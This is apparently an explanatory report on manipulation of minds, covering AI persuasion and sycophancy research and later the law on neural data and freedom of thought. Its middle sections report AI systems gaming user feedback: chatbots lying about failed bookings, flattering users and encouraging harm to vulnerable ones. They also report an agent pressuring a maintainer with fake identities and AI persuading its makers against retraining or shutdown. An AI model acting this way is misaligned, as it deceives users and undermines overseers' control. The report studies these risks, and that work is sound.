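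Governments can also research ways of altering minds in secret. From 1953, the CIA ran a programme called MKUltra, which funded experiments with LSD, hypnosis and other methods, some on people who hadn't consented. The CIA found no reliable way of controlling anyone. In 1973, the agency's director ordered the files destroyed. Journalists and congressional investigators exposed the programme over the next few years, and in 1977 a freedom of information request turned up about 20,000 pages that had survived because they were misfiled among financial records.

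### Why a ruler might want a divided public

These campaigns all try to win people over, but Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model in *Polarization by Design* to argue that a ruling elite might sometimes prefer a divided public.

In the model, every citizen supports one of two policies, and the majority decides. The policy that suits the elite varies randomly between periods, and the elite learns which it is only when each period begins. The elite can then pay to change people's opinions. The cost rises faster than the number of people persuaded, because each additional person is harder to persuade. Opinions then stay the same until someone pays to change them again.

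Suppose that a ruler needs the support of a majority of 100 voters, and wants to open the border to trade in some years and close it in others. If 50 voters already support opening it, the ruler has to persuade one more, but if only ten do, the ruler has to persuade 41. If the cost of persuasion is the square of the number of voters persuaded, it is 1 unit in the first case and 1,681 in the second. Kunievsky lets the ruler decide a tie, so under his rule the ruler would have to persuade 0 voters in the first case and 40 in the second.

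Getting the policy it wants is worth 1,000 units a year to the ruler, which cares about two years. This year it wants to open the border, and 75 voters already agree. Next year it is equally likely to want the border open or closed. If it does nothing now, there is an even chance that it will need to convert 25 people next year at a cost of 625 units, an expected cost of about 313. If it instead turns eight supporters against opening now, for 64 units, and converts the other 17 next year if necessary, its total expected cost falls to about 209. The remaining 67 supporters are still enough to open the border this year.

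An evenly divided public is valuable to the ruler as insurance, because the ruler can then adopt either policy at little cost. The ruler therefore pays to weaken a majority that agrees with it. Kunievsky proves that a lone elite never moves opinion away from an even split, however far ahead it looks, and that it moves opinion towards an even split faster when persuasion gets cheaper.

The threat of a rival can lead a ruler to unite a public that the ruler would otherwise divide. Suppose the ruler has 75 supporters, and an opposing party that always wants the opposite policy takes power next year. The rival would spend up to 1,000 units to get its way, enough to convert 31 people but not 32. It could therefore overturn a majority of 75 but not one of 82. The ruler can win the seven extra supporters now for 49 units. Since there is an even chance that the ruler would still want an open border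 next year, the expected benefit is 500.

The next table shows what happens as persuasion gets cheaper. The middle column starts from a more united public, in which 90 voters agree with a lone ruler and 10 don't.

| Cost of converting *n* voters | What the lone ruler does | Smallest majority that is safe from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | Leaves opinion alone | 82 |
| *n*² ÷ 2 | Turns 13 supporters against its own policy | 95 |
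| *n*² ÷ 4 | Turns 13 supporters against its own policy | None |

Competition protects agreement only while persuasion is fairly expensive. If persuasion cost a quarter of its original price, the rival could overturn even unanimous agreement, so the current ruler would have no reason to build such agreement. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, opinion under two competing elites then also drifts towards an even split.

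### How well the model fits real governments

The model depends on opinions lasting, but most of the measured effect of AI persuasion fades within months. If eight converts return to their old views before next year, the ruler has wasted its money and should have waited. The insurance argument applies better to slow influences such as schooling than to chatbot conversations.

AI also hasn't made persuasion nearly as cheap as the bottom row of the table assumes. Chen and colleagues' estimate implies that it cuts the cost of persuading a voter by a quarter to a half. A government that controls a popular chatbot or feed could probably cut the cost further, because it wouldn't have to pay to reach people. But the model assumes that only the ruling elite persuades anyone in a given period, while in a democracy the opposition, the press and foreign governments all respond with their own persuasion.

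The model also measures how evenly opinion is split, not how hostile the two sides are. Fifty people who mildly prefer an open border and 50 who mildly prefer a closed one count as maximally polarised, though they might get on well. A government could also use the same technology to bring people together. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found in two randomised experiments that chatbots reduced polarisation among Americans. This shows that the technology need not divide people, but it doesn't contradict Kunievsky, who is concerned with how an elite would choose to use it.

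China seems to have a lone elite, yet its government promotes agreement at home. This is weak evidence against the model because the model is about democracies, where a leader needs a majority to act. The Communist Party doesn't have to win a vote before it changes policy, and it has more to fear from organised opposition than from a public that is slow to accept the change. The "Uncle Spam" comments on both sides of the tariff debate are closer to what the model predicts, but a foreign government may post such comments simply to weaken a rival.

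A fairer test would be to study democratic governments that reversed a popular policy, such as a trade agreement or an alliance. If Kunievsky is right, the media they controlled should have begun to cover the opposing side more favorably while the old policy was still in force.

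## Can an AI system learn to manipulate people without being told to?

An AI system can learn to manipulate people without being told to, because training reinforces whatever raises the system's score. When people supply that score, the system can raise it by changing them. Researchers have produced this behavior in experiments with simulated users. The clearest case among real users is milder. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it made the chatbot too flattering.

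### When changing the user pays

Suppose a feed's only objective is clicks. If it shows a user posts she already likes, she clicks half the time. If it instead shows her provocative posts for the first five steps, she clicks only 20% of the time during those steps, but she becomes angry and absorbed and then clicks 90% of the time.

| Steps so far | Clicks if the feed leaves her alone | Clicks if it provokes her first |
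|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 41.5 |

Provoking her loses the feed 1.5 clicks over the first five steps and gains it 0.4 at every step after that, for a net gain from the ninth step on. The change in her doesn't have to be permanent, because the feed would still gain slightly if she calmed down after four of those later steps. Her anger doesn't count against the feed, because the objective includes only clicks.

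A system that looks only one step ahead compares 20% with 50% and never provokes her. A system that plans indefinitely will provoke her if the weight it gives to clicks falls by less than about 16% with each step into the future.

Engineers might therefore try to keep the system short-sighted, but the company's own product tests can undo this. Suppose the company tests several short-sighted versions of the feed, one of which happens to provoke people, and keeps whichever earns the most clicks. The provoking version would win a test of nine steps but not one of eight. A longer test is normally a sensible way to weed out clickbait, which attracts people at first and then drives them away, but here it leads the company to choose the wrong version.

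*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated the problem in toy simulations. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, but a short-sighted one normally doesn't pursue the second option. When an outer training loop ran several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, users' interests in a simulated news service drifted sooner, faster and further. Moving the copies between separate simulated environments, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused, solved the problem in simpler tests but not in the news service.

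Short-sighted systems can also change people by accident. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove those preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. In the click example, this could happen if provocative posts also got more clicks straight away.

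The researchers suggest using records of past behaviour to predict such shifts before launch, and penalising a recommender that moves people far from where randomly chosen content would have taken them. The penalty worked in their simulation, but it would also penalise some welcome changes, such as a love of jazz that a random feed would never have produced.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate users' preferences in practice. The experiment on X has since found a lasting effect on which accounts people follow, but it didn't show that the algorithm promoted those accounts because changing people helped it meet its objective.

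### Learning from thumbs-up ratings

Users can rate every answer a chatbot gives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on such ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The main chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training.

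Within a few rounds of further training, the model behaved badly in all four settings the researchers tried. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme. It left out the dangers when users were considering something harmful, and in conversations resembling therapy it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal.

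In a variation on the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

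The chatbot's written reasoning would also make any law that requires intent harder to apply. That reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so an investigator might read a manipulative model's reasoning and find only stated concern for the user.

The researchers designed some of their users to reward harmful answers. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to exploit such people, but not how common they are. The models were small and are now old. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and attempts to train on conversations of up to ten exchanges were unstable and produced no more harm. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of the long-term manipulation in the click example. But it suggests that limiting a system to short-term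 rewards does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately.

A study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, tested a related effect with real people. According to Williams and colleagues, it found that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead the people who rate its answers to factual and coding questions. Those raters were harder to mislead in one respect, because a model usually knows nothing about the person rating it and can't adapt to individual weaknesses.

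### Competing for an audience

An audience's approval can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned two small open models to sell products, win votes and attract social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o mini played 20 people and picked the message each one preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winners. In the version reported here, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

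| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

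Nine of the ten rates rose, but most increases were small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation rate fell on the same task.

It's also unclear whether the deception persuaded the simulated shoppers. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products about 40% more often, yet they beat the original pitches only 50.5% of the time. The shoppers may have liked a more enthusiastic style that came with the extra false claims, rather than the claims themselves.

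In one check, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the tuned Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Text that appeals to simulated shoppers therefore seems to appeal somewhat to real ones, but the check didn't test whether the false claims made the descriptions more appealing.

El and Zou blame competition, and rival sellers do have a reason to tune their models this way. But a monopolist that trained its model on customers' approval would presumably get much the same result, so breaking up a dominant supplier wouldn't by itself remove the problem.

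### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

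OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and outsiders can't verify it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific check for sycophancy before release, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' reactions. Like the outer loop in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, the trial selected a version that scored well, regardless of how it achieved that score.

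The episode makes it more plausible that ratings like those in the simulated experiments can push a real product towards sycophancy. It doesn't confirm the more alarming result about vulnerable minorities, because OpenAI reported no sign that the model treated some users worse than others. OpenAI probably acted so quickly because the flattery was obvious, and a model that manipulated only one user in 50 would have been much harder to notice. Training on user feedback may also explain some of the companion apps' manipulative farewells.

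### What sycophancy does to people's judgement

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research finding that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. Obvious flattery may be an exception, but users can't give a thumbs-down to sycophancy they don't notice.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a quarrel. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

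In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot afterwards rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot was designed not to be sycophantic. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment measured intentions, so it's unclear whether they actually apologised less.

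In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

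People with opposite leanings who talked to the sycophantic chatbot made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had talked to no chatbot. The fear had been that sycophancy would move them further apart, and 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would do this. A version prompted to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't push them apart.

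The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a more honest one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser. An adviser that tends to agree with you can still mention something you hadn't considered, and in the tasks with correct answers, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

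The topic probably matters too. A chatbot can tell a user a good deal about investing that they don't know, but in a quarrel between flatmates it has only the user's account. If it accepts that account without question, it has little useful information to offer that would make up for this.

A chatbot can also mislead people through the examples it chooses, even without flattering them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the examples in its default manner, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the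 examples were random sets that fitted the rule.

The researchers show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would be misled in this way if she didn't know how the chatbot picked its examples. Suppose she considers her guess and the real rule equally likely. Her guess would always produce numbers that go up by two, while the real rule would do so, say, one time in ten. Each such example should multiply the odds in favour of her guess by ten, so after two she would be 99% sure of it. But the chatbot had picked both examples to match what she had said, so they gave no evidence about whether she was right.

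An explicitly flattering version did no worse than the default one, with 11.8% of participants finding the rule. So the problem in this game seems to have been the choice of examples more than the tone. More people dropped out when the examples were random, which may have exaggerated their advantage somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a fivefold difference.

### Do people want a sycophantic chatbot?

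Developers have more reason to tolerate sycophancy if users prefer it. In the decision tasks, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy, which is some evidence that the market isn't rewarding more flattery.

People seem more likely to prefer a flattering chatbot when they discuss personal problems. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. Of the three, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. The incentive to flatter may therefore be strongest in the personal conversations where a second opinion would be most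 useful.

The same researchers assigned 1,364 people to different chatbots, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot talked to it about a personal matter every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with a neutral chatbot. They didn't spend less time with other people.

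That difference is small, but the study is valuable because most persuasion research measures a single conversation. It also suggests that sycophancy could weaken one of the best protections against bad advice, a friend who disagrees. Warning users may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which labels reduced trust in a sycophantic chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence.

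### Persuasion as a means to an AI's own ends

In all these cases, influencing people raised the system's score because the score depended on their reactions. An AI system might also learn to persuade people as a step towards some other goal. If it had a misaligned objective, one that its makers didn't want, they could refuse it access, retrain it or switch it off. Persuading them not to would help it achieve almost any goal.

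In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent under test used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer who had refused it.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that powerful persuasion could arrive before AI that is dangerous in other ways. Language models already wrote well, and persuasion provides quick feedback. A developer can find out in minutes whether someone clicked, agreed or bought something, but needs years to find out whether a plan for running a company worked. Businesses and political movements would also pay for the results. Barnes worried mainly that people would lose the ability to reach better views through argument and correct their mistakes, including mistakes about AI, and less that an AI would plot to seize power.

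Her point about feedback applies better to momentary reactions than to lasting beliefs. Most of the measured effect of AI persuasion fades within months, so a developer who wanted to train a model to instill lasting beliefs would have to wait months for each set of results. The petition experiments also suggest that a model trained to win agreement wouldn't necessarily be good at getting people to act.

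The persuasion experiments also give little sign that AI is irresistible, but they measured average effects on strangers. An AI that needed permission to use a computer system would have to persuade only the person in charge of that system, and could try many times. People could ask a second AI for advice about the first, which would help as long as the two didn't share a fault.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their culture without any AI trying to take it. Ideas and customs have always spread through people, so those that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out. As AI systems write, select and discuss more of what people read, ideas could increasingly spread because they suit those systems or the measures companies use to train them. Culture could then drift away from human interests, and people would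 have less power to correct it if they also mattered less as workers and voters.

One objection is that human culture was never very well protected. Smoking spread across the world although it killed many smokers, and tobacco companies shaped the culture around it for profit. This weakens the contrast between past and future, but it's hardly reassuring, since reversing the trend took decades.

A stronger objection is that people are still the audience, and they can stop reading, demand something better or use AI to find out how a feed is influencing them. The quick withdrawal of the flattering update shows that users and companies can sometimes correct a mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a way things could go wrong, but nobody has measured whether culture is drifting in this direction or worked out how to tell such a drift from ordinary changes in taste.

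People may also come to defend systems that please them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Their reasons included its writing style and the habits they had built around it, and there is no sign that the model had encouraged them to campaign. But a company will find it harder to withdraw a harmful model if part of the harm is that the model makes people fond of it.

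## Is there a legal right to freedom from mental interference, and does it cover brain devices?

International law protects freedom of thought absolutely, and on a reasonable reading it prohibits forcing a brain device on someone. But courts have almost never applied the right, and it gives little protection to someone who buys a headset and agrees to its terms. Chile and six US states have passed laws specifically on brain data. Several of these laws don't apply when a company infers the same information from what people type or click.

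### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member countries, gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this right in *General comment No. 22* (1993) as covering thought "on all matters" and adds that governments can't suspend it even in a public emergency. Governments may restrict how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but never thought itself.

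The treaty doesn't define thought. The UN's first full attempt to explain the right was *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by its Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert. The report proposes four elements: nobody may force a person to reveal her thoughts, punish her for them, or alter them by impermissible means, and governments should create conditions in which people can think freely, such as access to information. The last element is the most contested. Some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that governments would use this duty to justify propaganda.

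Shaheed describes three ways of altering thought that could violate the right. Coercion relies on force or threats. Modification changes thoughts by acting directly on the brain's chemistry or function without free and informed consent. Secretly stimulating someone's brain would be a clear case. Manipulation works through the person's own psychology. To identify manipulation, he suggests asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence, how unequal the two sides were, and perhaps whether it did harm. Shaheed's report doesn't bind any court, and he says it doesn't settle what the right covers.

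### Why courts rarely apply it

Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so courts can't balance it against other interests as they can with privacy or free speech. If changing someone's mind with a clever advertisement violated this right, no public benefit could justify the advertisement. Judges therefore have good reason to read the right narrowly or to decide a case on other grounds.

They have usually done the latter. Shaheed found only one possible case in which the Human Rights Committee had considered a claimed violation of freedom of thought. It concerned Yong-Joo Kang, whom South Korea had held in solitary confinement for 13 years under a system for making prisoners renounce communist views. In two other cases, the committee found a violation of free expression and did not go on to consider freedom of thought.

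The European Court of Human Rights avoided the question in a case that centred on an attempt to change people's minds. In 1984, the Catalan police helped families take relatives who belonged to a suspected sect to a hotel for ten days of "deprogramming". The court ruled in 1999 that Spain had violated the relatives' right to liberty, and saw no need to examine whether it had also violated their freedom of thought.

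The treaty also binds governments rather than companies. A user who objected to a firm's headset would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her. She couldn't easily make that argument in the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI. The United States joined the treaty on the understanding that its courts wouldn't apply Article 18 directly, and China has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

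### What consumer headsets measure

Consumer headsets have only a few electrodes. Emotiv's Insight has five, while a routine hospital recording uses about 20. The headsets' software gives rough scores for states such as attention or relaxation, but it can't read sentences from brain activity.

Such a headset can still reveal more than its owner intends. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues had people wear a 14-electrode Emotiv headset while looking at pictures of bank cards, digits, faces and places. The brain responds slightly differently to something familiar or significant. The researchers used that difference to reduce their uncertainty about private facts, such as a person's bank or month of birth, by about 15% to 40% compared with guessing. This falls far short of reading minds, and it works only if the attacker also controls what the person sees, as a company that sells both the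 headset and the app on the screen would.

### What laboratories and hospitals have achieved

Implants can do much more. In a clinical trial reported in 2024, a man who had largely lost his speech to motor neurone disease tried to speak, and a computer turned the signals from 256 electrodes in his brain into words. It got 97.5% of the words right with a vocabulary of 125,000. In conversation he managed about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of normal speed.

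Inner speech is harder to decode. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues reported tests with four people with implants, some of whom imagined saying sentences without trying to move their mouths. With a vocabulary of the same size, the software got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. It also picked up some numbers when participants silently counted shapes, although nobody had asked them to imagine speaking. As a safeguard, the researchers then tried a decoder that stayed off until the user imagined a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

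Software can recover meaning from brain scans without surgery, but so far only when people cooperate extensively. In a 2023 study at the University of Texas, volunteers spent about 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories before software could produce loose paraphrases of new ones. It failed on people it hadn't been trained on, and volunteers could defeat it by silently naming animals. Another study, which Shaheed mentions, reported using brain scans to identify suicidal thoughts with 91% accuracy, but it was retracted in 2023 after other scientists showed that the method had exaggerated the result.

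Brain stimulation can change mood quickly and strongly. In a case published in 1999, doctors in Paris were adjusting the electrodes of a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Within seconds of stimulation at one site, she became deeply sad, and she soon said she no longer wanted to live. She recovered less than 90 seconds after the doctors switched the stimulation off. They had reached the site by surgery and hadn't intended the effect.

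Stimulation from outside the skull is much weaker. In a trial of 174 people with depression, 45% of those who used an electrical stimulation headset at home for ten weeks recovered, compared with 22% of those who used a sham device. Another large trial, in patients already taking antidepressants, found no benefit over a sham. US regulators approved the home headset for prescription use in December 2025. These devices may improve mood, but nobody has shown that they can give a person a particular opinion, as a chatbot sometimes can in ten minutes.

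### Who holds the recordings

The maker of a consumer brain headset usually holds the data the device records. In 2024, the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group co-founded by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, reviewed the policies of 30 companies that sell such devices. All but one appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. Almost two-thirds could share data with others in some circumstances, and only 14 let users delete it. The foundation wants stricter laws, and a privacy policy doesn't show what a company actually does with the data. Even so, the review suggests that most owners of these headsets rely on the maker to limit its own use of their data.

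Employers, schools and courts have used brain recordings too. Mining companies give drivers caps that detect fatigue, which can prevent fatal crashes. In 2018, the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese power company was monitoring workers' emotions through sensors in their caps and claimed large financial gains from it. Outside experts doubted that the sensors could monitor emotions. The next year, after a public outcry, a primary school in China stopped using headbands that measured pupils' attention and sent the results to their teachers. Shaheed describes an Indian murder trial in which the court accepted a brain test as evidence that the defendant had lied about her memories, and sentenced her to life in prison.

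An inaccurate device can therefore do as much damage as an accurate one. A worker may lose her job if her headset wrongly records her as inattentive, and a more accurate headset would expose her actual state of mind. Shaheed's second element covers both cases, because he thinks punishing people for their supposed thoughts can violate the right whether or not the inference is correct.

### The proposed rights

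In 2017, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights in response to brain technology. Cognitive liberty would let people use such technology or refuse it. Mental privacy would protect brain data from unauthorised access, and mental integrity would forbid harmful changes made without consent. Psychological continuity would protect people's sense of who they are, even from changes that do no other harm.

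In her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*, the legal scholar Nita Farahany uses "cognitive liberty" more broadly, to mean self-determination over one's own brain and mental experience. She wants to achieve it mainly by updating the interpretation of existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. Some of the groups that Shaheed consulted think cognitive liberty also includes the choice to take mind-altering drugs. A right to control one's own mind protects people from outside interference, but it also limits how far a government may restrict what they do to their own minds for their own protection.

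### Chile and the Emotiv case

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution, with an amendment that requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment's leading supporter, Senator Guido Girardi, later bought an Emotiv Insight headset and sued Emotiv, complaining that the company stored his brain recordings on its own servers and that he couldn't export them without a paid licence.

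Chile's Supreme Court ruled in Girardi's favour in August 2023. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. The court held that such research needed its own consent, ordered the company to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Girardi didn't have to show that anyone had used the data to influence him. The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a protection against a foreign company. The new amendment may not have been necessary, though, because the judges also relied on the older right to privacy.

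### American state laws

In the United States, state bills to protect brain data have had rare support from both parties. California's bill passed 38 to 0 in one chamber and 76 to 0 in the other, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), testimony to Vermont's legislature. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the votes in Colorado and Montana were also unanimous or nearly so. Most of these states added neural data to existing privacy laws.

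The details differ in ways that matter:

- Colorado protects neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, "for identification purposes", according to the definition quoted in Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. A company that uses a headset only to measure attention may therefore escape the rule.
- Montana's law leaves out information that companies derive from physical signs of neural activity, as Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains. California similarly excludes anything inferred from non-neural information.
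- Connecticut covers only the brain and spinal cord. A wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand falls outside its definition.
- Delaware's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes furthest. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* (2026) describes a rule that companies must get opt-in consent before processing neural data. It also treats inferences from other data as sensitive if someone uses them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category.

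Vermont's law may have the least effect, although it looks the most ambitious. As introduced, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) listed cognitive liberty among its rights. It required written consent before anyone collected data from a brain-computer interface, and separate consent for each way a device might bypass a person's conscious decisions. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $10,000. The bill would also have barred suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling what users told them, or using it to choose and personalise most advertisements.

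Legislators removed all of this before the House passed the bill. The text that the Vermont General Assembly adopted recognises six rights, including freedom of thought and "mental and neural data privacy", but defines none of them and sets no penalties. An advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions and further protections. Until the legislature adds such protections, the rights are a statement of principle that a Vermonter with a complaint about her headset has no obvious way to enforce.

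### UNESCO and Washington

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. Farahany co-chaired the expert group that drafted it. The recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy and prevent misuse at work, and it warns about products that influence behaviour or encourage dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. It also covers other data from which mental states can be inferred, according to ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026). The recommendation isn't legally binding, so its effect depends on what each country does with it.

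The United States has no federal law on neural data. Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but only case by case. Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would order the commission to study neural data and related data that can reveal mental states, and to report within a year, but it wouldn't directly change current law. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *MIND Act of 2025*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

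### Do people need new rights?

Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar who has written in favour of freedom of thought, argued in 2022 that countries should not adopt the proposed neurorights. In his view, inventing a right for each new technology weakens existing rights, and the proposals treat the brain as more exceptional than it is. His argument is supported by India's experience, where the Supreme Court banned compulsory brain tests two years after the murder conviction, relying on the ordinary rights against self-incrimination and to personal liberty.

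Supporters of neurorights can reply that courts have had decades to develop freedom of thought and have mostly declined. That is a good argument for clearer law, but not necessarily for new rights. Delaware gave companies a specific duty without creating a new human right, while Vermont recognised six rights but didn't say what anybody has to do. It seems to matter most that a law defines the conduct it forbids and gives someone the power to punish it.

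The second criticism is harder to answer. Companies can learn a lot about people's mental states without measuring their brain activity. In 2018, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of 114 patients who were later diagnosed with depression with those of 569 who weren't. Given one patient from each group, their software could pick out the depressed one 69% of the time. Shaheed reports allegations that loan apps in Kenya did something similar to the timed loan offer, mining phone data to predict when users were most vulnerable to predatory offers.

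Some advocates of neurorights now accept this point. In 2024, Ienca and Farahany joined Patrick Magee in proposing protection for all "cognitive biometric" data, including eye movements and heart rate when companies use them to infer mental states. But almost any record of behaviour reveals something about a person's mind, and if the law required consent for all of it, people would probably click through the requests without reading them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* asks whether mental privacy is separate from other kinds of privacy.

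There are still reasons to treat brain recordings with extra care. People can decide what to type but have little control over what their brains emit, and better software may one day extract more from recordings that companies already hold. In 2026, the UK's data protection regulator asked 20 members of the public about this. They regarded brain data as fundamentally different and wanted a separate legal category for it, according to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar*. They were surprised to learn that UK law doesn't automatically give brain data the special protection that health data receives.

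### A headset and a chatbot

Suppose a woman buys a headset that scores her attention while she studies. The maker sells the scores to an online shop, which sends her offers when she is tired. She also tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has been depressed, and the chatbot company uses this to decide when to offer her a subscription. The table shows whether each law gives special protection to the scores and to what she told the chatbot.

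| Law | Attention score | Message about depression |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought (Article 18) | Probably not, since nobody made her wear the headset | Probably not, since she chose to reveal it |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Only through the general right to privacy |
| Colorado | Probably not, unless someone uses the data to identify her | Yes, as health data |
| Delaware, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, as health data |
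| UK | Not automatically | Yes, as health data |

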